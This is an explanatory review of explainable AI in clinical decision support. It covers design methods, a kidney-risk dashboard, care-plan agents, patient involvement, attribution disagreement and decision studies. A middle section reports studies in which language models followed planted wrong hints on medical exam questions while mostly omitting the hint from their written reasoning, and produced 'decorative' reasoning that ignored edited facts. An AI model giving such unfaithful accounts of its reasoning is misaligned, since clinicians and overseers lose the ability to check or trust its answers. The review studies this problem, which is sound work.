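The protocol is most useful at the fifth step, which turns a doctor's question into an instruction for a programmer. If the program doesn't record the rules it applies as it runs, nobody can add a reliable trace afterwards.

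Other steps depend heavily on the designer's judgement. The ontology's sample questions for counterfactual explanations include "What other factors about the patient does the system know of?" This question is about what the record contains and doesn't propose changing it, so a designer who matched it to a counterfactual would build a feature that didn't answer it. The third step gives no rule for choosing between explanations when there isn't room for all of them. The protocol ends once the designer has encoded the explanations, with no step for showing them to the users who asked the questions.

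### A dashboard for kidney risk

The group's later system, described in *Informing Clinical Assessment by Contextualizing Post-Hoc Explanations of Risk Prediction Models* (Chari, Acharya and colleagues, 2023), predicts a risk instead of recommending a drug. The group chose chronic kidney disease, a common complication of type 2 diabetes that often goes undiagnosed. Their early interviews suggested that primary-care doctors, especially less experienced ones, had the most to gain. When a patient is first diagnosed with type 2 diabetes, the software estimates their chance of developing kidney disease within a year.

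The researchers trained the risk model, a neural network, on insurance claims and health records of patients diagnosed with diabetes between the ages of 19 and 64. The records came from a database of more than five million Americans with commercial insurance. SHAP then divides a patient's risk among the factors that contribute to it, and language models search the American Diabetes Association's 2021 guidelines for relevant passages. A dashboard shows the risk, these factors and a list of questions that the doctor can click on to see the answers.

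The questions cover the patient's diabetes, predicted risk, the factors behind that risk, medicines and test results. The software fills in question templates with details from the record. It looks up the answers about diabetes and risk in its own data and searches 2,379 sentences from the guidelines for the rest.

One screen shows a patient with a 66.35% risk and the question of what can be done about high blood pressure. The software's answer is a long sentence it had found, listing the conditions that doctors should consider when they set targets and choose drugs. The sentence is on the right topic but doesn't answer the question, because it doesn't give a target or name a drug.

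The researchers tested this search on 71 questions about diseases, and the top-ranked sentence was relevant a little under half the time, even with the best models. For diabetes drugs it was relevant about 90% of the time, but they tested only six questions. Drugs were probably easier because guidelines mention them by name. One researcher marked the correct answers by hand, and a clinician on the team checked some of them.

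The dashboard's comparison figures could also mislead a doctor. The dashboard compares the patient's risk with the average for people on Medicare, the American public insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over. Every patient in the study was under 65 at diagnosis. A 50-year-old with a high risk for their age could look fairly safe compared with people 20 years older.

#### What the four experts asked for

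The researchers prepared 175 questions with answers for 20 patients and held individual sessions with four medical experts. Each expert reviewed three of the patients, picked at random, so the panel saw at most 12. The experts imagined preparing to treat a new patient and thought aloud while a researcher operated the dashboard on their instructions. All 20 patients came from the high-risk group, so nobody commented on how the dashboard explains a low risk.

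Three of the researchers read the transcripts and grouped the comments into four themes with 12 sub-themes. By their count, the system covered six of the 12.

| Theme | A question from the sessions | What the system covered | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of context | "how does a skull fracture elevate CKD risk?" | Background on the patient's diabetes, the kidney risk and each factor | Nothing, by the team's count |
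| Pointing to action | "what factors can be changed?" | How kidney risk affects treatment decisions | Marking the factors a doctor can influence; suggesting ways to lower the risk |
| Patient data | "what does their eGFR progression look like?" | Some test results | Related diagnoses; the patient's history over time |
| Outside knowledge | "what drugs they are on currently have a bad renal impact?" | Links to published articles | Drug databases; familiar disease categories |

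All four experts saw value in linking the kidney risk to the patient's other conditions and to guideline advice. One learned something new about coeliac disease and abdominal pain in people with diabetes. The sessions took place partway through development, so the team could still change the interface and the question-answering software in response.

Searching the diabetes guidelines more thoroughly wouldn't answer the question about the skull fracture, because they don't cover skull fractures. The model's only inputs were diagnoses, age group and sex, so a fracture could appear among the reasons for a kidney prediction. The fracture might be a sign of general frailty or frequent hospital visits, or a coincidence in the data. The dashboard needed a way to show that a factor had contributed to the estimate but had no known medical link to the predicted condition.

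One expert said that the patient's eGFR would be important to show for kidney disease, but the model hadn't used it. Showing it gives the doctor better information, but could also suggest that the risk estimate already accounts for it. If the eGFR is poor and the predicted risk is low, the doctor needs to know that the model didn't use the eGFR. The simplest remedy is to label each fact to show whether the model used it.

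The lack of advice on how to lower the risk is more serious. The experts wanted this advice, but SHAP can't provide it, and the researchers listed it as future work. It would need evidence about treatments for the particular patient, so a system that gave it would be closer to the diabetes prototype than to a risk model.

A discussion with a clinical expert also showed that doctors would use the dashboard differently on different visits. A doctor meeting a patient for the first time wants to understand what contributes to the risk. If the patient has been coming for years, the doctor is more interested in why the risk has changed since the last visit and whether treatment is working. The prototype covered only the first diagnosis.

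### What has replaced the 2023 language models

The dashboard used BERT, a language model from 2018, and four related models trained on scientific or medical text. In this system, the models could only find and rank sentences that were already in the guidelines. Large language models that write their own answers have since replaced them for this kind of work. These newer models can combine guideline passages with facts from the record to write an answer about the patient, and agents based on them can look up several documents in turn. The doctor no longer has to apply a general sentence to the patient, but the answer can now contain claims that aren't in the guideline or the record.

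Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues (2025), in *MetaExplainer*, describe a system from an intermediate stage. It works in three stages:

- In the "decompose" stage, a language model turns the user's question into a form that a program can use, including the type of explanation it calls for.
- In the "delegate" stage, the software uses the ontology to pick a suitable explanation method, such as SHAP, and runs it.
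- In the "synthesis" stage, a language model writes up the result in ordinary language.

This automates most of the work the protocol leaves to a designer. The results were poor by current standards, partly because the researchers ran their experiments in 2024 with models such as Llama 3. The software scored 59% on translating the facts in a question into logical form, using a measure that counts both errors and omissions. The finished text scored only 25% on whether the output of the explanation methods supported its statements.

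The patient in the worked example is a 55-year-old man with a body mass index of 18, but the system's data came only from women. The output includes a notice that no record matches him, then gives averages for the data anyway. It also presents two rules as the basis for the prediction, one of which puts people with a body mass index of 32.25 or less in the group without diabetes. If the model predicted diabetes for this man, that rule can't be the reason.

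Twenty university students and researchers who worked with AI tested MetaExplainer, and none were clinicians. More than 90% wanted to know more about what the AI had done, but only a third gave a neutral or higher rating to the statement that they liked using the system for decisions.

### A care plan that shows its support

*Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system that supports teams of Australian clinicians who plan care for people with chronic diseases. The researchers interviewed clinicians in detail and joined team meetings, where they saw which documents the clinicians consulted and how they challenged one another's reasoning. They used what they learned to set requirements for a language-model agent that drafts care plans.

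The main requirement is that each item in the plan must be listed with its support. An item from a guideline needs both evidence from the patient's record and a medical rule. An item already in the record, such as an existing treatment, can rely on the record alone. If an item has no listed support, the system keeps it visible so that a clinician can review it.

For the invented patient, the evidence would be her diabetes and heart failure, and the rule would be the guideline's recommendation of an SGLT2 inhibitor for people with both. The agent would decide that the rule makes the drug worth considering for her, and the plan would say "Discuss an SGLT2 inhibitor with the patient". A clinician could check each part separately and might find, for example, that the heart failure is an error in the record or that the rule is out of date.

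Xu and colleagues base this structure on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of an argument, which includes a place for a rebuttal, meaning a circumstance in which the conclusion wouldn't hold. The care-plan version lists the evidence, the rule, its application and the resulting item, but no rebuttal. The patient's recurrent thrush, a reason against the drug, would have no obvious place in the chain. This omission matters because the clinicians whom Bussone and colleagues studied in 2015 were already asking for evidence against a suggestion.

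The evidence that the system helps consists of two incidents. In one, a dietitian asked about a bowel-cancer test that the record listed as pending. The agent pointed out that the patient was outside the age range in which the government automatically sends out the test, and a clinician confirmed that the record was wrong. In the other, the agent suggested ways to prepare vegetables that would reduce a patient's potassium intake, which matched the dietitian's advice. Both are encouraging, but the paper doesn't report how often the agent was wrong.

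The researchers also gave the agent care plans that clinicians had approved, as examples to imitate. Approved plans contain professional judgement that nobody has written down as a rule, but they also contain omissions. In the OPADE study of the 1990s, hospital doctors left drug interactions out of their written explanations, although patients often asked about them. An agent that learned from those doctors would probably leave out drug interactions too.

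### Other routes from needs to design

Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues (2021), in *Human-centered XAI*, designed explanations for software that supports diagnosis in children. They ran one study with experienced paediatricians to find out what the software should explain, then another to test the resulting designs with users, a step the ontology's protocol lacks. They published the designs as reusable patterns that other teams can adapt.

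Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2023), in *Co-design of Human-centered, Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Support*, started with an explanation method suited to medical records and built a first interface around it. Healthcare providers tried the interface, and the team redesigned it in response to their complaints. The explanations increased the participants' trust in the system, which is good only if the system is reliable. Starting with an explanation method is quicker, but participants can only react to what it produces. If the screen shows reasons for a prediction, they are unlikely to ask for a treatment comparison.

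Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser (2020) held group interviews with nurses and doctors about a model that predicts the risk of death in children's intensive care units. They showed the groups several displays of the same feature attributions. The information people wanted varied with their role and their knowledge of predictive models, and they preferred displays that took less effort to read. Showing several versions at once makes a design easier to criticise, because people don't have to invent the alternatives themselves.

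*Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions* (Jacobs, He and colleagues, 2021) is about software for choosing antidepressants. The researchers concluded that a system should offer explanations on demand, and that these should address differences between its predictions and current standards of care. They also thought that clinicians and patients should be able to use the system together.

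This suggests a much smaller design than the diabetes prototype, which has different explanations for different stages of work. The invented patient's GP would probably see very little unless the system recommended the sulfonylurea. The smaller design is better for a busy clinic as long as the guideline fits the patient, but it would have missed the thrush because the recommendation still followed the guideline.

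### How far can designers rely on these sessions?

All the sessions had few participants, with three specialists on the diabetes panel and four experts for the kidney dashboard. A few people can identify a missing feature, and a single expert asking what a skull fracture has to do with kidneys is reason enough to re-examine the model. But groups this small can't establish which features most doctors need, or justify leaving a feature out because nobody asked for it. The diabetes panel also consisted entirely of specialists, while the kidney dashboard was for primary-care doctors, most of whom know less about diabetes and have less time for each patient.

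Participants also describe what they would do, which may differ from what they do on a busy day. The kidney experts had a researcher to operate the dashboard and no patient waiting, so it was easy to ask for drug databases, test histories and published articles. If the team had added everything, a doctor in a ten-minute appointment might not have opened any of it. The care-plan researchers avoided part of this problem by watching real meetings, although people may behave differently when researchers are in the room.

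Real use has revealed problems that a session would probably miss. For *Implementation, Adoption, and Scaling Workgroup*, Lobach, Heaney-Huls and colleagues (2024) interviewed the leaders of nine American projects on patient-centred decision support. In one project, technical limits kept information from patients off the screens that clinicians normally used. Clinicians didn't consistently look at it, and patients came to think less of the tool. In a walkthrough, the mock-up would put this information right in front of clinicians, so they could sincerely say it was valuable.

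Designers could check stated needs by recording which explanations clinicians open once the system is running, and whether their decisions change afterwards. Few projects seem able to do this well. In *Real-World Performance Measurement of Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support Tools*, Dullabh, Zott and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 American projects and described measurement gaps that make it hard to assess the effect on decisions. Click counts would also need careful reading, because an explanation that nobody opens may be useless, or it may be there for the one patient in 50 whose recommendation looks wrong.

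### Patients in the design process

No patients took part in the diabetes panel, the walkthrough or the kidney sessions. The protocol doesn't exclude them, because its first step only requires a study of users, but whoever runs the study decides who counts as a user. If the users are all doctors, the list won't include the questions that patients have asked since the 1990s about alcohol, driving and missed doses, and the later steps can't add them.

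Patients can also change what a tool is for. In *Strategic Patient Involvement in Medical AI Co-Design*, Arbelaez Ossa, Boonstra and colleagues (2026) ran a two-day workshop with 11 people who had experience of heart failure. After an online course and a webinar about AI, the participants discussed a tool intended to predict cardiovascular risk and help emergency doctors decide who could safely go home.

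Two groups of patients, working separately, reached similar designs. Both turned a tool for clinicians into one for patients. They wanted it to consider the whole person as well as the emergency department results, and to explain itself in layers that patients could choose to open. They preferred an actionable description of the risk to a number, and wanted the system to withhold any prediction it couldn't make reliably.

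The kidney dashboard, which shows a risk of 66.35%, is almost the opposite of this design. The decimal places suggest a precision that the model doesn't have. But a description alone can leave out too much. "A moderately raised risk" means different things to different people, and a patient weighing thrush against heart protection needs to know roughly how many people the drug helps. A layered explanation can address this by giving the description first, then the count out of 100 for anyone who wants it.

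Withholding unreliable predictions also has a drawback. A model is usually least reliable for people who were rare in its training data, such as those with unusual combinations of illnesses, and their doctors may be the ones who most need help. The system could at least tell the doctors why it gave no prediction, so that they don't take the lack of one as reassurance.

The workshop's 11 participants were willing to prepare for it and give up two days, so they were probably more interested in AI than most patients. Two of the paper's authors were also unusually involved, as members of the European Society of Cardiology's patient forum.

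#### Why patients are hard to involve

Heaney-Huls, Lobach and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Engagement Strategies and Challenges in Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, studied 12 projects that the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality had funded. They found six obstacles, four of them in the design work:

- Some groups of people were underrepresented among the participants.
- Some patients took little part in group sessions.
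- The feedback often didn't lead to changes that the designers could make.
- Teams lacked the staff and resources to make sense of what patients had told them.

The other two came later, when few patients took up the technology and it didn't fit well into their daily lives. The researchers interviewed the people who ran the projects, not the patients, so these are the project teams' explanations of why involving patients was difficult, and a patient who stopped using an app might give a different reason.

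The earlier report by many of the same people covers nine projects, eight of which had involved patients in design. One team found that video calls attracted people who were already comfortable with computers, which left out those most likely to struggle with the finished tool. Another noticed that talkative members of a focus group seemed to overwhelm the others. Patients also worried about giving the wrong answer, even though there wasn't one.

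Two teams complained that patients strayed from the subject of the tool. When researchers asked about a screen design, for example, patients said how they felt about reminders to stop smoking. Some of these comments couldn't have changed the software, but a patient who dislikes the reminders has explained why they might ignore the tool, which is more useful than an opinion about the layout. The heart-failure patients' request for a tool of their own would also have been off the subject in a session about screens for emergency doctors.

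Timing made this worse in one project, where the team showed patients draft screens and only then realised that it should have started by asking what problem patients wanted to solve and how they already made decisions with their doctors. By then it was too late to redesign much in response to the answers. The diabetes prototype's team used a better order, discussing needs before showing a mock-up, but only with clinicians.

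The project leaders suggested several remedies. They recommended paying participants, as one health system did, because unpaid volunteers tend to be a narrower group. They also suggested individual interviews for people who don't speak up in groups. One project gave patients two short clinical stories to read beforehand, so that the discussion had something concrete to start from. Another brought technical staff into the sessions to say at once whether an idea was feasible and suggest an alternative if it wasn't. One team advised leaving time at the end to show patients what had changed because of their comments.

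## Does an explanation match the patient record and the system's reasoning?

Clinicians and patients in a design session can judge whether an explanation is clear and useful, but they can rarely check whether it is true. A satisfying explanation can still misstate the patient record or misapply medical knowledge. It can also be unfaithful, meaning that it gives a reason that played no part in the system's output. Unfaithfulness is the hardest of these faults to notice, because a doctor can look up the record and the guideline but usually can't look inside the system.

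Suppose the invented patient's GP reads, "The software recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor because she has heart failure." Her record lists heart failure and the trials support the drug, so the sentence passes the first two checks. But suppose the program never reads the list of diagnoses. It suggests this drug for everyone whose HbA1c is above 8%, and a language model added the reason afterwards. The advice is right for her, but the explanation is unfaithful. A GP who believed it would wrongly expect the system to suggest the drug for the next patient with heart failure, whose HbA1c is 7.2%.

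The usual test of faithfulness is to remove the stated reason and run the system again. If the recommendation stays the same without the heart failure diagnosis, the system probably didn't depend on it. But her record also lists furosemide, which many people with heart failure take. The system could infer the disease from the drug, so removing the diagnosis may change nothing even if the system uses both.

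### Why attribution methods disagree

Developers often use feature attributions to show what a model relied on, but two attribution methods can give quite different results for the same model. Alalawi (2026), in *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, trained five models on the age, sex and ten blood measurements of 615 people to tell blood donors from patients at three stages of liver disease. For each of the 20 combinations of model and group, the top five features from two attribution methods, SHAP and LIME, had between one and four in common. Two random picks of five from 12 features would share about two on average, so the smallest overlaps were no better than chance. Only 21 of the 615 people had fibrosis and 30 had cirrhosis, which probably made the explanations for those groups less stable.

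The methods also measure different things. For example, a model might estimate an 18% risk if the record shows heart failure or furosemide, and 10% if it shows neither. If a patient's record shows both, removing either one alone changes nothing, so a method that removes one fact at a time gives each an importance of zero. SHAP gives each 4 percentage points, because it averages over the order in which it adds them, and whichever comes first adds 8 points while the other adds none. Both results are correct, but a doctor would get a very different impression of what mattered depending on which one they saw.

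In *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, Kishore and Navaneethan (2026) found a similar case in a model with 12 features. High blood pressure ranked first by SHAP and last by permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among patients and measures how much accuracy falls. The data also had a separate column for hypertension, which the model could use to partly make up for the shuffled values.

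Chance adds to the disagreement. KernelSHAP, a common version of SHAP, and LIME both use random samples, so running either one again on the same patient data changes the scores, as *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) points out. Model training is also partly random. In *Signal or noise?*, neural networks trained on the same heart tracings from different random starting points performed about equally well, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that, across 20 datasets, pairs of models that made the same prediction differed on at least one of their top three features 76.8% of the time.

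In those last two studies, every explanation may have been faithful, because two models can reach the same answer in different ways. An attribution describes one model, so it would be a mistake to read it as a fact about the patient's disease. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement is informative only when the methods address the same question, with the same output and reference group. A developer can at least run the chosen method several times and leave out any "top reason" that changes between runs. The Australian clinicians who weren't bothered by conflicting methods had no way to do this at the bedside.

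An explanation that looks right to an expert can be less faithful to the model's reasoning. *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* compared methods that highlight the parts of a tissue image behind a cancer prediction. GradCAM++, which maps the regions that most activated the neural network, agreed best with pathologists' outlines of the tumour. Their overlap averaged 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to Yesil Science's *AI Explanations for Cancer Diagnosis Face Trade-Offs* (2026). SHAP was the most faithful to the model. The study used a single public collection of images, but the difference makes sense. If a model based its answer on a speck of dust, a faithful map would highlight the dust, and pathologists would rate the map poorly.

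### Reasoning that a language model writes

A language model can turn test results into readable prose but may leave out what drove the prediction. In *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026), language models explained another model's estimates of the risk of death in intensive care. Splitting the task into steps made the explanations more readable and improved their use of guidelines. It didn't reliably recover the features that had most influenced the estimate, although the comparison with SHAP covered only 14 cases.

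When a language model makes the recommendation, it can write out steps before its answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. These steps can leave out what led to the answer, though readers naturally assume they show it. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, adding a hint that named one option as correct. When the hint was wrong, the models followed it in 74% to 85% of cases. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude 4.1 Opus mentioned it about half the time. When a model didn't mention the hint, the reader got a medical argument for an answer that the model had mostly taken from the hint. A wrong diagnosis in a referral letter might have a similar effect, though the study didn't test that.

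The same researchers asked each model for up to five reasoning steps, each with a quotation from the question. When they blanked out the quotations one at a time, the answer changed only about 10% of the time. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports a similar test of six other models on 150 questions. Only 23.3% of the clinical concepts the models cited changed the answer when removed.

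These low figures are weaker evidence than the results with hints. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a model can use a clue and still answer correctly without it. That may also explain why the cited concepts in Bolla and colleagues' study mattered more for wrong answers (39.8%) than for right ones (21.2%). Losing one clue should be more likely to change a shaky guess than a well-supported answer. The researchers instead suspect that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and rationalise them later.

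Another approach is to change a fact and check whether the written reasoning takes the change into account. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, edited medical questions by reversing a symptom, swapping "acute" for "chronic", or changing the patient's age or sex. Across 11 open models, the models kept their answer and did not mention the change in their reasoning for 72.9% of these edits. Two clinicians judged that the original answer was still defensible after 98.5% of the edits they reviewed, so keeping it was usually reasonable, but overlooking the new fact was harder to justify. For example, when a question about preventing acute mountain sickness was changed to ask about the chronic form, one model still reasoned about the acute form.

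Xu and colleagues also altered or deleted steps in the reasoning itself, which barely affected accuracy. They call such reasoning "decorative" because it doesn't determine the answer. This is a weaker criticism than calling it unfaithful, because decorative reasoning can still help a reader check the answer.

All three studies used multiple-choice questions, and the 11 open models were small. Much stronger models have come out since, so the rates may well be different now. Better accuracy won't show that a model's explanations match its reasoning, because a model can be right for reasons it doesn't give. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), an October review, calls faithfulness the clearest gap in current tests of clinical reasoning. It found no clinical study that had compared a model's written reasoning with its internal computation.

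Readers have trouble noticing the gap themselves. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten laypeople rate the three models' replies to 30 real health questions. The physicians found clear differences in accuracy and possible harm, while the laypeople rated all three models about equally well.

#### Why written steps look like understanding

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, November 2026) describes how this misreading might happen. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" resemble a person thinking, so the user treats the system as something that can reason. That alone doesn't make people defer to it, because they wouldn't trust just anyone who can reason to calculate a drug dose. People defer when they also believe that the system knows more than they do, and the reputation of computers for precision encourages that belief.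 Users often see only a summary by a smaller model or a label such as "evaluating" instead of the full chain of thought.

The researchers conclude that people should avoid asking models for user-facing reasons. Their argument is conceptual, not experimental, and the recommendation goes too far for clinical use, because a GP who gets a drug name with no reasons has nothing to check. The text should instead be presented as a justification, with evidence for each claim and a clear statement that it isn't a record of how the model reached its answer. Lack and colleagues are right that even a perfectly faithful explanation can describe how a system reached a wrong answer, so they want trust in a tool to rest on clinical studies of its results.

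### Answers that cite the patient's notes

A justification is easier to check if each sentence points to a passage in the patient's record. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2025) introduces a test of this called ArchEHR-QA. No public collection held both patients' questions and their records, so the researchers paired real posts from a health forum with similar anonymised hospital notes. They edited the posts slightly to fit the notes, for example by changing "mother" to "father". In each of the 134 cases, reviewers marked the sentences essential to an answer, and a clinician wrote a reference answer of about 75 words.

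An explanation can cite the patient record accurately and still be wrong. In one case, a man asked why his 59-year-old father had emergency surgery for a bulge in the aorta, the body's main artery. The notes record that the bulge had ruptured and that the father's heart stopped twice during the operation. A system answered that surgeons operated because of the rupture, and cited the right sentences. It then added that the operation saved his life "after he experienced cardiac arrest twice during the operation", citing the sentence about the arrests. But the arrests happened during the operation, so they can't be the reason for starting it. The clinician's own answer made the same mistake, treating the arrests as a sign that surgery was necessary.

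Llama 4, the best of the three open models in the 2025 tests, had an F1 score of 51.8% for citing the essential sentences. F1 penalises both missed and unnecessary sentences. A perfect score isn't realistic, since clinicians who reviewed the original relevance labels agreed with only 77% of them. The models also left out critical evidence and sometimes added claims that contradicted the notes or had no basis in them. Newer models probably do better.

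Models did best when they wrote the answer first and looked for citations afterwards. *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) also uses this order, which its title calls "Answer-First Evidence Grounding". This is a sensible way to check an answer against the record, but it doesn't make the answer faithful. The citation shows, at best, that a passage supports the sentence, and the model may have written the sentence without relying on that passage.

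The 2026 ArchEHR-QA task has 167 cases and scores four steps separately, according to *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026). A system has to restate the patient's question in at most 15 words, find the smallest set of supporting sentences, write an answer, and match a clinician's answer to the notes sentence by sentence. Separate scores help a developer see whether a bad answer came from missing the evidence or from misusing it. But citations protect a patient only if someone opens them, and Lack and colleagues cite a study in which fewer than 1% of people who saw Google's AI summaries clicked a link to check the source.

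### Explanations limited to a recorded trace

A stricter approach limits the software to writing what follows from a stored record of the rules it applied, much as MYCIN did in the 1970s. Das, Sil and Sarkar (2026), in *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning*, describe an October 2026 system that does this for dengue, malaria and influenza. For each patient and disease, it records the facts, the rule, the conclusion and the reason or source. It can recommend a confirmatory test only if the result is missing from the data and an approved list links that test to the disease. A fixed program then writes the report. Das and colleagues leave using a language model for the wording to future work, so they haven't tested whether such a model would stay within the record.

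The researchers audited the system on 11,289 patients from six public datasets, of whom 6,720 came from the dengue and malaria data and the rest from an influenza study. All 203,202 scores they compared in the explanations matched the underlying output. Labels showing whether a finding was available were consistent in 99.29% of 1.7 million rows, and every mismatch came from one of five repeated patterns in the data. The researchers planted 450 errors, such as an invented rule or a nonexistent source file, and a checking program caught them all.

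The audit shows that the explanations agree with the system's stored output and that its recommendations follow its own rules. It doesn't show that the rules are medically sound, that the diagnoses are right or that doctors make better decisions with the reports. Clinicians reviewed only the recommendation policy. The planted errors were of five kinds and were introduced one at a time. The source check confirmed that a file existed, but not that it supported the claim.

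The diagnoses come from an earlier program, which Das (2026) tested on the same six datasets in *Training-Free Clinical Reasoning through Medical Ontologies and Cognitive Mapping*. Its accuracy ranged from 99.6% on one dengue dataset to 55.8% on another, where a flawless trace could therefore accompany a wrong diagnosis almost half the time.

The trace also leaves out part of the system's reasoning. The earlier program assigns diagnoses by sorting all the patients in a dataset into two groups, so one patient's diagnosis can depend on who else is in the dataset. None of the six kinds of step in the trace covers this sorting.

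Tying a system to rules doesn't have to make it less accurate. In *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026), a language model that had only a list of danger signs caught 56.5% of emergencies. With structured rules, it caught 83.7%. A version that also made each decision auditable caught 81.0%, with an overlapping uncertainty range. The study therefore doesn't show that auditing reduces accuracy, but it doesn't rule out a few more missed emergencies in every hundred.

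### Normal, missing or never recorded

Das and colleagues' system distinguishes a finding that someone checked and found normal from one that nobody checked, a difference that much software confuses. The invented patient's record needs a further distinction, because she has had thrush four times and the record has no entry about it.

| In the record | What it means | What the explanation should tell the GP |
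|---|---|---|
| A normal potassium result | Someone measured it | "Potassium was normal on 3 March." |
| No weight | The value is missing | "Her weight is not on file and could change the choice of drug." |
| No mention of genital infections | She may have had none, or nobody wrote them down | "No genital infections recorded. Please ask her." |

The third row is the easiest to get wrong. A language model that summarises the record could easily change "no genital infections recorded", which is true of the file, to "no history of genital infections", which is an untrue claim about the patient.

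Whether a finding is normal, incomplete or missing can change the advice. Das and colleagues ran 30 patients against each of the three diseases, then repeated the 90 runs with normal, incomplete and missing findings all treated as missing. The recommended actions changed in 20 runs. Ten lost an urgent review for a warning sign of severe dengue because the software had only partial information about a sign of thickened blood and now treated it as missing. The other ten gained a test for dengue or influenza. If the software wrongly marks a finding as observed, it could also fail to recommend a test that the patient needs. Negative test results need a date too, because a negative dengue test early in the illness doesn't rule out the disease.

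Many prediction models fill in missing values in the patient record, which hides the gaps. *Alert-List Concordance for Evaluating Imputation Strategies in ICU Sepsis Prediction* (2026) compared methods for doing this, such as carrying the last measurement forward. For each pair of methods, only 42% to 61% of the patients flagged by at least one were flagged by both. Whether a patient set off an alarm could therefore depend on how the missing values were filled in.

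In Kishore and Navaneethan's diabetes data, 71.7% of the training records had no HbA1c or glucose result, mostly because they came from a telephone survey. The researchers filled in the missing values with the median. This reduced the share of the prediction that SHAP attributed to the two tests, so an explanation could make the main tests for diabetes look unimportant. A display should label any filled-in value as an estimate, not as the patient's result.

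Wrong entries are harder to catch than missing ones. If someone typed the invented patient's eGFR as 32 instead of 62, an explanation that cited 32 would match the record and might accurately reflect the system's reasoning. It would also wrongly tell the GP that the SGLT2 inhibitor would do little for her glucose, and the GP might add a second drug that she doesn't need. Checking the explanation against the record can't reveal this error, but checking against other evidence might, such as an earlier eGFR of 64 with no illness in between. Afolabi and colleagues list contradictory vital signs, inconsistent test results and notes mixed up between patients among the problems researchers should test language models on next. Until someone does, the software should show the date and source of each value it relies on and flag any that differ sharply from earlier results, so that the GP can repeat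 the test before changing the treatment.

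## Do explanations lead to better decisions?

An explanation can match the patient record and the system's reasoning without improving the decision. To test whether it helps, researchers compare the decisions people make on similar cases with and without the explanation. The fairest comparison is with the same recommendation on its own, because good advice can improve a decision without any explanation. Some published figures come from comparing explained AI with no AI, so they combine the effect of the explanation with the effect of the recommendation.

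### Does medical context add anything?

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) describes the most direct test. The participants were 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. Each worked through six short written cases with each of three displays: the system's result alone, the result with SHAP, and the result with SHAP and a clinical interpretation. They made a decision, saw the display, and then decided again.

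The researchers measured how far each display moved the doctors, using a figure called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final decision − first decision) ÷ (system's advice − first decision)

If a doctor plans to give two units of blood, the system suggests four, and the doctor settles on three, the weight of advice is 0.5. It is 0 if the doctor ignores the advice and 1 if the doctor adopts it fully.

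| Doctors | Result only | Result and SHAP | Result, SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty (senior doctors) | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

Among residents, SHAP alone moved the average by 0.08, and adding medical context through the clinical interpretation moved it by a further 0.14. But the differences among fellows and among doctors in surgical departments were small enough to be chance. Usability ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 60 to 69 to 73 across the three displays, and trust and satisfaction rose too.

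All of these figures measure approval of the advice, not whether the final blood orders were right. If the system had recommended too much blood, the display with the highest weight of advice would have done the most harm. The satisfaction scores are also hard to interpret, because the questionnaire asked doctors how satisfied they were with an explanation even when the screen had none. No display gave the clinical interpretation without SHAP, so the experiment can't show whether the interpretation alone would have worked as well.

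### Following wrong advice and ignoring right advice

Over-reliance means following a system's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. A good explanation would reduce both. One that only makes advice more persuasive will reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance, so researchers have to look separately at cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

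*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that Columbia DBMI summarised and *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. In one of them, 623 members of the public judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs, each one with and without AI. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two.

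Each person saw one of four displays, assigned at random. One showed only the model's prediction and confidence. The others added a heat map of the areas that influenced the model, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a 2023 language model that can interpret images.

Average accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy people gained when the AI was right and lost when it was wrong. The last three columns are calculations from those two figures. If the AI is wrong in a share w of cases, the net change is (1 − w) × gain − w × loss.

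| Display | AI right | AI wrong | Net if wrong 1 time in 10 | Net if wrong 1 time in 6 (as tested) | Net if wrong 4 times in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +6.3 | +4.7 | −0.7 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +7.0 | +5.4 | −0.4 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +8.1 | +6.3 | −0.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +10.0 | +7.7 | −0.4 |

In this experiment, the written explanation helped most when the AI was right and hurt most when it was wrong. All four displays start to do more harm than good when the AI is wrong about 37% to 39% of the time. At lower error rates, which include any realistic one, the written explanation gave the highest average accuracy and was also the most persuasive, although news reports stressed its harm.

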